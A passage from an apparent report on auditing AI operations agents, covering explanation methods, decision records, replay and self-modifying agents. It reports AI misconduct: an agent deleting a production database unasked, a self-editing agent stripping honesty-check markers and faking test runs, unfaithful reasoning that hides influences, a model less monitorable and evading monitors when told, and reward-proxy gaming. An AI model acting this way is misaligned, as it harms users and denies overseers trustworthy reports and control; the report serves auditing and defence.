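The same problem affects any rule chosen for its average result. Suppose rule X saves 10 servers on 95 of 100 workloads but needs 60 more on the other five, while rule Y saves 4 on every workload. X saves 6.5 on average, so a search based on averages would choose it. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each new rule with the old one on the same workloads and scores it by the average of the worst 5% of differences. Y then scores better, because it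 saves 4 servers in its worst cases while X needs 60 more. A rule that saves servers on average across its worst 5% of workloads must also save servers on average overall.

The researchers tested both objectives on rules for admitting requests to a shared AI processor, using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Rules tuned for the average beat first come, first served by 30% on average, but did worse on 7.5% of request streams. These rules turned away small requests to keep room for larger ones, and this approach failed when a stream ended early. Rules tuned for the worst 5% did worse than first come, first served on fewer than 0.01% of streams, but their average gain was only 12%.

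Packing virtual machines onto Azure servers is closer to Borg's task, and the trade-off disappeared there. Even the rules tuned for the average improved on the worst 5% of workloads, and the more cautious rules did better on both measures. Google's rule may therefore be robust as well. But on artificial workloads with the same two resources, none of the cautious rules passed a statistical test requiring 99% confidence in an improvement, and passing would not show that a rule works on a different mix of workloads. Google reports an average gain but not how many data centres or periods did worse under the new rule than under the old one, although its simulator could presumably count them.

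### Limits around a controller, or inspection before use

Software applies limits to every action the cooling system takes, while the scheduling rule relies mainly on people reading and testing it once, before it acts on its own. Inspection works because the rule stays the same until an engineer replaces it. In the 2022 cooling trials, the neural networks retrained every day, a mild form of self-modification, so an inspection would have been out of date within a day, but the limits still applied after each retraining.

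Limits do not detect decisions that are safe but poor. A controller that wasted a tenth of its energy while keeping every temperature within range would pass both of Google's checks. Luo and colleagues could have detected that waste because they kept comparing the controller with the ordinary rules. Reading the scheduling rule's code will not show that the workload has changed, but Google could make a similar comparison by running the old rule in part of its fleet.

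People can also learn from a controller they can't read. Google's operators learned from the 2016 recommendations to spread the cooling load over more equipment. Luo and colleagues found that their controller sometimes ran the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which saved more energy in the chillers than the towers' extra work used. They worked this out by studying the controller's behaviour, much as Herrmann and Pallez did with the harder FunSearch rule. Explaining an opaque model's individual decisions to an auditor is a separate problem.

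An operations agent that writes a new command during an outage leaves little time to inspect the command, so it needs limits like those on the cooling system. But the controller in the 2022 trials could change only 12 settings, most of them numbers with a clear range. An agent with a command line can do far more, and its owners would find it much harder to list what it must not do.

As with AlphaEvolve, a language model could write a repair procedure for a familiar fault in advance, engineers could read and test it, and the live system could run it without the model. Malik's tested playbooks already do part of this. The approach needs a reliable way to score results automatically, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge for AlphaEvolve. Google could replay its past workloads to score a scheduling rule, but few companies have enough records of a rare outage to score a repair the same way.

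## What an explanation can prove to an auditor

An auditor usually has to judge a decision months later, from whatever the company stored. Suppose the online shop lets its agent restart programs unattended. A learned model scores each program's risk of failing soon, and the agent investigates any score above 0.7. At 02:14, the checkout program scores 0.9. The agent reads some logs and restarts the program. The errors stop, but the restart cuts off twelve customers who were paying.

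| The auditor's question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The log of commands and their results |
| Under which rule? | The result of the policy check, with the version of the policy |
| By whose authority? | The account, its permissions and any approval |
| On what evidence? | A log of what the agent read, plus an explanation of which parts mattered |
| Would it happen again? | Repeated tests, or an explanation good enough to predict from |

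An auditor can answer the first three questions from good logs, without any explanation. Identifying the evidence behind the agent's action is harder, because a log may list forty messages that the agent read without showing which of them led to the restart. Vendors offer several kinds of explanation to fill this gap, and they don't all explain the same thing.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the shop's risk model has two inputs, processor (CPU) use and the error rate. The score is 0.1 when both are normal, 0.4 when only CPU use is high, 0.3 when only the error rate is high and 0.9 when both are high.

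The restart followed a score of 0.9, which is 0.8 above the baseline. To divide the 0.8, the method raises the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

| Order | CPU adds | Errors add |
|---|---|---|
| CPU first | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Errors first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

CPU use therefore contributes 0.45 and errors contribute 0.35. For *n* inputs, let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the inputs in the set *S* have their actual values and the rest are at baseline. The contribution of input *i* is

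*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. Two inputs require four scores, but thirty require more than a billion, so software normally estimates the result from a sample.

The calculation uses only the model and its inputs, so it can explain why the model gave a high score but not what was wrong with the checkout. If a new release never clears its cache, memory fills, payments slow down, and both CPU use and errors rise. A failing disk or a surge of customers might produce the same two readings, and the attribution would again be 0.45 and 0.35.

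Even if the explanation is meant only to account for the score, its result depends on how engineers describe the inputs. Suppose they add a second CPU sensor that always agrees with the first, and the model treats CPU use as high if either sensor does. Every score stays the same, but the two sensors now split the credit, getting 0.2 each, while errors get 0.4 and move to the top of the list. An auditor who reads only the ranking would reach a different conclusion about the same restart.

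### Counterfactuals and causal graphs

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. The checkout would have scored 0.3 with normal CPU use, or 0.4 with a normal error rate. Either score is below the threshold of 0.7, so the agent would not have investigated. Both explanations are true, and a vendor can choose which one to display. A manager who sees only the first may buy faster processors, which would not clear the cache.

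An auditor can test a counterfactual by running the model again with the changed input. This shows how the model behaves, but not that lower CPU use would have prevented the fault.

For that, engineers need a causal graph, a map with arrows from causes to effects. In the shop, the arrows would run from the new release to memory use, and from there to slow payments, retries and high CPU use. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures* divides earlier methods into those that trace a failure back through a known graph and those that ignore the graph and test which parts of the system changed their behaviour. The paper treats the task as a graph search. If a fault spreads down a chain of eight services, an engineer can test the fourth. If it behaves abnormally, the cause is among the first four, and if not, it is among the last four. Each test halves the number of candidates,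 so three tests are enough to find the cause.

Engineers can also test a causal claim by intervening. At the shop, they can install the old release on a copy of the system, send it traffic and see whether memory still fills. But an incorrect graph would lead them to test the wrong thing, and even a correct graph can contain paths that the fault did not take. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave language models a map of each system and asked for the cause of a fault and the path it had taken. In one set-up, Meta's Llama 3.3 had a valid path among its top three answers in 78% of cases, but a fully correct diagnosis in only 29%.

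### What a language model writes about its own decision

The agent explains the restart in ordinary prose, so this explanation is the easiest to read, but it is also the hardest to test. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the answer. The chain is faithful to the extent that it describes what actually produced the answer.

Researchers can test this by planting an influence on a model's answer. In 2025, Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer, and checked whether models that switched to the hinted answer mentioned the hint in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is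 not necessarily honest. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those cases. Individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, with no clear relation to size. Another grading method put the average at 83%, so the figures depend on the grading. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit, the grading was more generous or the model had been updated. Each model answered each question without a hint only once, so a few of the switches may have been chance.

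The two kinds of hint that models acknowledged least often were a claim that they had chosen the same answer before (36%) and an expert's opinion (54%). An operations agent regularly encounters both. Its memory may record that it restarted the checkout after the last such alarm, and an engineer's note in the ticket may blame the checkout again. Either could determine what the agent does without appearing in its stated reasons.

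In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in their working text in about 88% of cases, but in their final answers in only 29%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked for a single answer, which left little reason to mention anything else. Either way, a company that stores only the agent's closing summary loses most of the admissions.

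Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful (2025)* reports unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer with a different argument. For example, an agent might answer yes to both "Did the database fail before the checkout?" and "Did the checkout fail before the database?" Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

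Newer models can be harder to monitor. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a person or program was less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

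Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so it shows what the model can do when told to and doesn't establish how it behaves during an ordinary repair. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, but a model can behave better and still leave an auditor with weaker evidence of what it did. Astra also had the highest pass rate in Incident-Arena, so a company that picks its agent by repair skill may end up with one whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

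Astra's looped architecture runs data through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen without any text. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies eventually extending the method until nobody can read the reasoning at all.

### The PocketOS "confession" as evidence

The text the PocketOS agent wrote after deleting the database is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision produced after it was made. Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes the agent as telling Crane, "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it." Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes another part of the answer, "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch".

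The model could write this from the conversation alone, which contained its earlier commands, its instructions and an accusing question. It had no record of the computation that produced the deletion. An auditor could use a log of the agent's requests to confirm its admission that it had not opened Railway's documentation, but could not confirm from any log that it "decided" anything in order to fix the mismatch, although the order of events fits that account.

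The weight of a confession depends on how likely the agent would have been to write it if something else had happened. Suppose there are two equally likely explanations. Either the agent guessed that the volume belonged to staging, or it read a file that wrongly labelled the volume as staging. Suppose also that the agent would apologise for guessing in 95% of cases if it had guessed, and in 90% if the file had misled it, because it tends to accept an accusation. After reading the confession, the probability that it guessed is

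0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The confession barely moves the probability that the agent guessed from 50%. Now suppose the request log contains no file that could have misled the agent. That would happen 95% of the time if the agent had guessed and 5% of the time if a file had misled it, so the log alone raises the probability of a guess from 50% to 95%. These numbers are invented, but a company can estimate how often the model confesses in each case by giving it several transcripts with known causes, asking the same angry question and counting the confessions.

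A model that is given the answer can build a chain of reasoning that the evidence alone would not have singled out. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data? (2026)* acknowledges this weakness in its own method, which gave an agent the correct cause of a fault and had it reconstruct the reasoning that should have led there. An agent that explains its own restart has the same problem, because it already knows which action it has to justify.

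### Right diagnoses by incomplete reasoning

A correct diagnosis doesn't show an auditor that the agent's reasoning was sound. *Cloud-OpsBench (2026)* measured diagnosis and reasoning separately. Its designers caused 754 faults in Kubernetes test systems and listed the facts that would establish each cause. In one case, traffic could not reach a program because the label in the routing settings did not match the label on the program. An agent that reads only one of these labels can name the right fault without having established the mismatch.

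GPT-5, a model from 2025, diagnosed the problem correctly in 68% of cases on each of two test applications. But it made nearly half of those correct diagnoses without collecting complete evidence (33% of all cases on one application and 29% on the other). To check whether their list of required facts was too strict, the researchers read 100 such runs from three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source. In 22, the agent had guessed while the evidence still allowed more than one explanation. In the other five, the agent had established the cause in a way the list had missed.

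Stopping at a familiar error message can be reasonable, and experienced engineers do it too. It may be good enough for restarting one of twenty web servers. But an agent that stops there hasn't confirmed which setting is wrong, so it can't be sure what to change, and the shortcut will fail when another fault produces the same message. Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, collected everything it needed and still named the wrong cause in about a fifth of cases.

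Coding agents have the same problem. *DataTrace (2026)* cites a study of "lucky passes", which are runs that pass their tests but reach the correct patch through chaotic or unverified steps. In that study, lucky passes made up between 0.5% and 23.2% of passing runs, depending on the model.

Riddell and colleagues looked for warning signs in the reasoning itself. They ran 48,000 diagnoses with six open models, had another language model label 16 kinds of reasoning failure, and found about five per run. Four of these clearly predicted wrong answers:

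- fixing on one hypothesis too early
- repeating steps without progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted

When one of the four signs was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. Fabricated and insufficient evidence were among the most common failures but not among the best predictors. In one workflow, long speculation was associated with more correct hypotheses. An auditor can reasonably treat the four signs as grounds for a closer look, but not as proof that a particular restart was wrong. The models tested were also older and weaker than those in current commercial agents.

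Comparing a written explanation with the correct one can mislead too. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench (2026)*, a model's explanation correctly described failed file uploads but attributed them to a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. Software that counts shared words still gave the explanation a high score because the correct one mostly described the symptoms, and a hurried reader could make the same mistake.

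### Do explanations help engineers judge?

An explanation can make engineers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review (2026)*, software engineers reported the most trust in an AI reviewer when it gave the fullest explanations, yet they also rejected more of its recommendations. They may have read the explanations critically, or the longer explanations may have given them more to disagree with. The study can't show which is true because it did not compare correct recommendations with flawed ones, which the researchers propose doing in a larger experiment.

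*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces (2026)* comes closer to operations work. It found that the style of explanation affected how accurate security analysts' decisions were, how well their trust matched the AI's reliability and how hard they had to work. It recommends giving experienced analysts counterfactuals they can manipulate themselves. The study used simulated tasks and a small group.

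A convincing test also needs mistakes that participants cannot spot without help, so *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations (2026)* uses difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. It controls how often the AI is right, because if the AI were almost always right, people who trusted it blindly would look like good judges. For the same reason, a high approval rate is weak evidence that the shop's reviewers judge well.

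The most practical approach is to give engineers something they can check. *Log-Insight (2026)* describes a diagnostic tool whose first users hesitated to act on generated summaries during an outage. Each report therefore lists the exact figures behind each hypothesis. For example, one host address appears in 15.3% of error logs and in no logs of successful requests. Engineers can repeat the database query in under 30 seconds, and they said this made them willing to use the reports.

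The check proves that the figure is correct, but not that the host caused the outage. Almost 85% of the error logs did not contain the host's address, so the host may explain only part of the failure, or the failure may have affected it too. *JustDiag! (2026)* would also show engineers the alternative causes and the remaining uncertainty, which makes such gaps easier to see, but it warns that people may still trust the diagnosis too much.

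### A decision record for one restart

Since the model's own account is weak evidence, the organization's decision record should include facts that don't depend on that account. The gateway or pipeline that executes the change should write the record, because an agent that writes its own can omit facts.

| Field | Content for the restart at 02:14 | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and times | A unique number, with the times of the alarm, proposal, check, command and result | The order of events, and whether a check was out of date |
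| Trigger | The alarm, the score of 0.9 and the version of the risk model | Why the agent started |
| Inputs | Every query the agent sent and every response it received, with times | What the agent could have known |
| System version | Model version and settings, instructions, tools and the memories it retrieved | Whether the system that acted is the one engineers tested |
| Proposal | The exact command, the alternatives considered and the expected effect | Whether the result matched the plan |
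| Stated reason | The agent's text, saved before the command ran and marked as unverified | Whether the reason agrees with the inputs |
| Policy result | The policy's version, each rule's result and whether the check could block | Which rule allowed the restart |
| Authority | The account, its permissions at that moment and the approval | Who is responsible |
| Action | The request as sent, and the reply | What happened |
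| Outcome | Error rates before and after, from a source the agent can't change, and the twelve lost payments | Whether the repair worked and whom it harmed |
| Reversal | The earlier state and how to restore it | Whether anyone could have undone the change |

For an unattended restart, the approval field should name the person who authorised this class of restart, with the date and the limits. If someone approved the particular change, the field should also record what appeared on that person's screen. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* similarly recommends logging which explanations a user viewed before acting.

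When the agent writes its reason also matters. Riddell and colleagues made their agents give a reason with every request for data, before the agents saw the response. Such reasons can still be unfaithful, but the agent can't have fitted them to the response. If the agent asks for memory readings "to rule out a leak", finds that memory is full and restarts the program anyway, the auditor can see the inconsistency.

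Full inputs may contain passwords and customers' details. The shop can encrypt these inputs, store them separately with stricter access, and keep only a reference in the main record. Some laws require logs of automated decisions or limit how long a company may keep personal data.

### Storage that reveals tampering

An engineer who made a mistake, or an attacker who has taken over an agent, may want to change the record afterwards. Tamper-evident storage doesn't prevent this, but it makes the change detectable. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter changes the fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is impractical. Each record's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

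*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is the new record, *hᵢ*₋₁ the previous fingerprint and *H* the hash function. If someone edits record 500, the record no longer matches its fingerprint, and correcting that fingerprint breaks the match at record 501.

An administrator with access to the whole file could recalculate every fingerprint from record 500 onwards, or delete the last few records. To catch this, the shop has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to a system the administrator does not control, such as an outside auditor's. If it does so every hour and makes 1,000 changes a day, the administrator can rewrite at most about 42 records undetected.

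The chain doesn't show that the records were true when the gateway wrote them, or that every change has a record. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion straight to Railway, so a gateway at PocketOS would have recorded nothing. The shop should therefore compare its records with the cloud provider's own log of requests and investigate any change that appears in only one of them. Likewise, if nobody can alter an entry in the AWS agent's journal, the entry proves what the agent wrote at the time, but the reasoning in it may still be unfaithful.

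Stored evidence must also be easy to retrieve. According to AWS documentation, no operation returns a single journal record by its identifier. A customer who wants to produce evidence of one restart should probably export the journal to its own store.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

Replay means running a past decision again from its record. For fixed software, this is a strong check. If the shop gives Open Policy Agent the stored request and the same version of the policy, it should get the same result. If it doesn't, the record is wrong or incomplete.

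To replay an agent, the shop also has to supply the responses the agent received, because the live system has changed since then. *Cloud-OpsBench* stores responses in advance, with an average of 599 per case for the smaller application, in about 3.5 megabytes, or roughly 6 kilobytes per response. At that size, an agent that sends seven queries per decision and makes 1,000 decisions a day would need about 15 gigabytes a year, so storage is not a serious obstacle. Coverage is a bigger problem, because the shop's record holds only the responses to queries the agent sent that night. If the replayed agent sends a different query, there is no stored response.

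It may well ask something else, for several reasons:

- A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among them at random. If it would choose a restart 60% of the time and a rollback 40%, two runs agree only 52% of the time.
- Setting the randomness to zero does not fully solve this. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. With about 16 digits of precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order depending on what else it is processing, which can tip a close choice between two words. Every later word may then differ.
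- The provider may have replaced the model. Young fixed the randomness settings but still could not rule out that the service had updated DeepSeek-R1 since Anthropic's test.
- The agent's memory, tools or instructions may have changed, including instructions that the vendor adds and the customer never sees.

If a single replay disagrees with the record, that isn't evidence of tampering, and a match doesn't prove that the agent would always act this way. Repeated replays are more useful. If 46 of 50 end in a restart, the auditor knows roughly how likely the agent is to choose a restart again.

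The shop can also apply the hint experiment to a real decision by replaying it with one piece of evidence removed. Suppose the ticket contained an engineer's note that blamed the checkout. The agent restarts the program in 46 of 50 runs with the note and in only 12 of 50 without it, so the note influenced the decision. If the agent's stated reason mentions only CPU use and errors, the auditor has shown, without knowing how the model works inside, that the reason was incomplete.

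The shop still has to test the system itself to find out whether the engineer was right about the checkout, because removing the note doesn't show that. Since October 2026, AWS has let customers fork an investigation from a message in its timeline, which may make it easier to compare runs with and without the note. The shop should make these comparisons within days of an incident it cares about, because nobody can repeat them once the provider withdraws the model.

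## Operations agents that change themselves

The engineer's note in that last example changed what the agent did, although nobody had touched its code or its model. The AWS agent now writes notes of this kind for itself after its own investigations. That is a mild form of self-modification, a change that a system makes to its own memory, instructions, tools, code or model weights (the numbers in a neural network that training sets). These five kinds of change differ in speed, visibility and how hard they are to undo:

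| What changes | How fast | Who can read the change | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: facts and lessons saved from earlier work | Seconds, or overnight | Anyone with access to the store, since it is ordinary text | Restore an earlier version, if the store keeps one |
| Instructions and skills: how to do a task | Minutes | The customer, except for instructions the vendor adds | Restore the old text |
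| Tools: programs the agent can call | Minutes to connect one | The customer sees the list, but the program behind a remote tool may change unannounced | Disconnect the tool, which does not undo what it did |
| The agent's own code | Minutes to edit, days or weeks to test | Engineers, line by line | Restore the old file, if the agent cannot alter the file history |
| Model weights | Hours to weeks | Nobody; people can only test the result | Load the old weights, if somebody kept them |

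Memories can affect an agent's behavior in much the same way as instructions. An agent will probably restart the checkout whether it reads the instruction "Restart the checkout when this alarm fires" or the memory "restarting the checkout has fixed this alarm four times."

### What the AWS agent learns

The AWS agent began with learned skills, AWS's term for files of knowledge that the agent generates from a customer's systems and its own past work. AWS's *Learned Skills* describes the first two. One maps the customer's accounts, code and monitoring. The other collects lessons about tools, for example from a query that failed because it targeted an account the agent couldn't reach. The agent regenerates this second skill every 30 investigations. If the agent has access to the live environment, it first tests each pattern there. It states confirmed patterns firmly, words unconfirmed ones cautiously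 and drops disproved ones.

In June 2026, AWS added memories to its DevOps Agent, each a single text file. According to AWS's *DevOps Agent Memories*, a separate learning agent runs once a day if there have been investigations in the past two weeks. For each alarm, it writes a file listing the kinds of cause behind earlier incidents, with evidence from each investigation. When the alarm fires again, the DevOps Agent reads that file before it starts work. In August, AWS moved the learned skills into memory too.

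Reflections followed on 4 September, letting the agent record a lesson for an alarm when a customer corrects a failed investigation. Suppose the online shop's agent attributes slow payments to the database, and an engineer replies that the new release never clears its cache. The next time the alarm fires, the agent can check recent releases first.

On 18 November, AWS added "memory dreaming" and a knowledge graph, which is a map of connected facts, to its documentation. Anthropic had already used the word "dreaming" for a feature of its own agents. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* describes that feature as reviewing past tasks and stored memory between sessions to find patterns and correct errors. The AWS version presumably does something similar, although the shared name doesn't establish that.

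AWS says the agent's capabilities "compound over time", but gives no figures for how much of its accuracy comes from learning. There are still good reasons to give an agent memory. Without it, the agent starts every investigation knowing nothing from earlier ones, and it repeats mistakes that somebody has already explained to it. An agent that doesn't learn also goes out of date as the organization's systems change.

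ENTER.CO's *AWS rediseña su plataforma para un usuario que no es humano* (2026) describes a shared version of Kiro in which one person's correction becomes a skill for the whole team. Didier Correa, who leads software engineering at a Colombian pension fund manager, told ENTER.CO that he sees an "enormous opportunity" in this, because the reasons for his team's past decisions are mostly in senior developers' heads. He also wants rules about what an agent may learn from. Without such rules, a wrong correction would also spread to the whole team.

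### What customers can inspect and undo

AWS gives customers considerable control over individual memories:

| To do this | A customer can | But |
|---|---|---|
| Read what the agent has learned | Open any memory in the web application | There can be 50 stores of 200 memories, or 10,000 files |
| Correct a lesson | Tell the agent in chat to change it | The chat agent writes to the store directly, so it can also save a misunderstanding |
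| Stop using a lesson | Switch off one memory or a whole store | The agent also loses whatever was right in it |
| Undo a change | Return to an earlier version, since each update creates one that nobody can alter | Each memory has its own history, and one night's learning may change many |

Other controls show where a change came from or what it did. AWS announced in May that CloudTrail records who changed skills, instructions and memories through the API. In October, AWS gave the learning agent a page with its own history and triggers, and let customers request a quality review that rates a finished investigation as helpful or not helpful. In November, it added automatic reviews of a sample of investigations and let customers replay an investigation and compare the two results. Replay is the most useful of these controls after a change to memory, because a lesson that seems sensible may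 still lead to a worse diagnosis.

Customers can also build their own agents on the service, and memory can connect these to the main agent. In August, Takayama, who tested the approved repair described earlier, set up an agent that writes a monthly security report (Takayama, 2026, *I tried creating a custom memory store with DevOps Agent*). The agent collects the month's security findings, compares them with the previous month's and then reads a store of known issues. Finally, it writes back what it has learned, including any new decisions to leave a finding unfixed.

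He sensibly barred the agent from saving figures that it can look up again and required its report to list accepted risks separately. But if the agent misread "fix after the holidays" as "accept this risk", its later reports would list an open vulnerability among the matters already decided.

A custom agent starts with no access to memory and can write only to custom stores that somebody attaches to it. The built-in agent, however, reads every store in the workspace, according to the AWS documentation that Takayama quotes. Anything an administrator lets a custom agent write can therefore reach the built-in agent, so the reporting agent's mistake could influence an agent that repairs production.

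### AOI: learning from failed diagnoses

The AWS agent's learning changes text. A research system named AOI also changed a model's weights, in a design that kept the learning part away from the live system. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, a different team from the one that tested agents on Azure, divided the work among four components:

- The Observer plans the investigation and never touches the live system.
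- The Probe runs commands that only read.
- The Executor makes changes. It accepts only commands on a fixed list and logs every action.
- The Compressor shortens the results, and the Observer sees nothing else.

Training changed the Observer's decisions but not the Executor's list of commands. A badly trained Observer could still request the wrong command from the list, such as a restart of the wrong program, but could not add a command to it.

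The Observer used Qwen3-14B, an open model small enough for a company to run on its own machines, so operational data would not have to leave the building. For each training step, the model proposed four possible decisions, and another language model scored them from 0 to 1. Training then made decisions with above-average scores more likely, in proportion to

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *Rᵢ* is the score of one decision, *μ* the average of the four and *σ* their standard deviation. If the scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the first decision gets about 1.34 and the last −1.34. If they are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the best gets 1.41, although all four are poor. The method rewards being better than the alternatives, so it depends on the model proposing something good in the first place.

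The training data came from 23 benchmark tasks, and the test used the other 63. Converted from percentages into tasks, the results were:

| Type of task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AOI before training (average) | AOI after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault (22 tasks) | 12 | 14.4 | 20 |
| Locate it (22) | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Find the root cause (12) | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Repair it (7) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All (63) | 26 | 21.2 | 27 |

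Yang and colleagues report that the trained system surpasses Sonnet, a much larger model, but the margin was one task, and the way the tasks were split into training and test sets helped the trained system. Sonnet had solved all 23 training tasks, so removing them lowered its score from 57% on the full benchmark to 41% on the remaining tasks. The trained system was also much better at detecting faults but worse at locating them. An operator who saw only the total score would take this for a general improvement and might then let the system make repairs, although training had not improved that skill.

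Only successful runs changed any weights, although the paper's title refers to turning failed runs into training signals. The Evolver, another trained model, rewrote each of Sonnet's 37 failed runs into a corrected plan, which the Observer received as a prompt when it tried the same task. With these plans, the untrained Observer's average success rate on those tasks rose from 24.9% to 29.7%, but the number of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts fell from 20 to 18. The trained Observer's average barely changed, from 33.5% to 33.8%. No version completed any of the three repair tasks.

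The gains are modest, and the corrected plans are meant for a repeat of the same fault, which may not happen. But correcting a plan is a safe way to learn and takes few resources. Engineers can read, edit or discard the plan, and the Observer doesn't have to follow it. The changes to the weights can also be undone, because training changed only a small add-on and left the original model intact. So far, AOI has learned only on a benchmark, not from a live system.

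### An agent that rewrote its own code

The theoretical Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The process started with an archive containing one simple coding agent. In each round, software picked an agent from the archive, and that agent studied its own failures and edited its own code. If the new version still worked, the software tested it on a programming benchmark and added it to the archive. AlphaEvolve searches in a similar way, but its language model edits a separate program, such as Google's scheduling rule, while the Darwin Gödel Machine edits the agent that makes the edits.

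After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20% at the start. On a second benchmark, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from the code around it, such as better tools for viewing and editing files. Choosing the best of many agents by their benchmark scores tends to overstate the winner's ability, but the improvements carried over to other language models and programming languages, so they weren't just adaptations to one test.

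The same process also defeated a check on the agents' honesty. Some agents had claimed to run tests they never ran. The researchers had the system work on this problem and measured progress with a check that looked for certain markers in the agent's records. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers, which it had been instructed not to do, and kept making things up. The researchers found out because they had saved every version and could read what had changed.

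The search kept whatever scored well, and disabling the measurement scored as well as honest behavior would have. That explains the result without assuming any intention to deceive. A company would face the same problem if its operations agent could edit both its own code and the code that records what it does.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm from ordinary learning, with no attacker involved. In one experiment, a coding agent at first refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, but only 54.4% once it could draw on memories of its earlier work. A plausible explanation is that those memories mostly showed the agent complying with requests. The researchers also found that agents wrote tools with security flaws and later reused them, and that models became less safe after training on material they had generated.

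A refusal rate measures how an agent responds to malicious requests, which an operations agent rarely gets from its own engineers. The result still matters here because the agent's behaviour shifted as examples of other behaviour accumulated alongside its safety instructions, which nobody had changed.

### How learning does harm

The simplest harm comes from reusing a wrong lesson. Suppose the shop's agent restarts the checkout, and the errors stop for a day because the restart empties the memory that the faulty release keeps filling. The agent saves "restarting fixes this alarm", reads it before its next investigation, restarts the checkout again and adds a second success to the file. Each repetition makes the lesson look better supported, although the agent has never tested an alternative. The agent's written reasons may not reveal the lesson's influence. When models in Young's experiment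 followed a claim about their own earlier choice, they usually did not report its influence.

An attacker can exploit this with a false log entry. Such an entry normally misleads one investigation, but if the agent saves a lesson from it, the lesson keeps misleading the agent after the log is gone.

An agent can also learn to improve a proxy, a measurement that stands in for what the company wants. Shao and colleagues describe a customer service agent that learned from past ratings to offer refunds nobody had asked for, because customers who got refunds gave high scores. For an operations agent, the proxy may be an alarm that has stopped or a rating of "helpful". The agent can stop an alarm by raising its threshold instead of fixing the problem.

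An agent's permissions tend to widen in small steps. When a repair fails because the agent lacks a permission, it will probably learn to ask for that permission next time. Each request is reasonable, but people rarely remove permissions the agent has stopped using. Memory can also make an accidental permission permanent. The agent at PocketOS found a powerful token in an unrelated file. If an agent saved the location of such a token, every agent that reads the same memory store could find it without searching.

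An approval can become outdated as an agent learns, even if everything it learns is correct. Suppose a manager allows unattended restarts "for memory leaks" after seeing what the agent classified as a leak in March. By June, the agent has learned to recognise leaks from fewer signs and restarts programs twice as often. The wording of the approval hasn't changed, but it now covers restarts based on criteria the manager never saw. European law has a related concept, "substantial modification", for changes that can make an earlier assessment of an AI system inadequate.

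### What 300 clean runs still show

Suppose the shop approves its agent for unattended restarts after 300 correct proposals in a row. The agent's error rate is then probably below 1%, by the error bound explained earlier. The agent now rewrites its memory every night.

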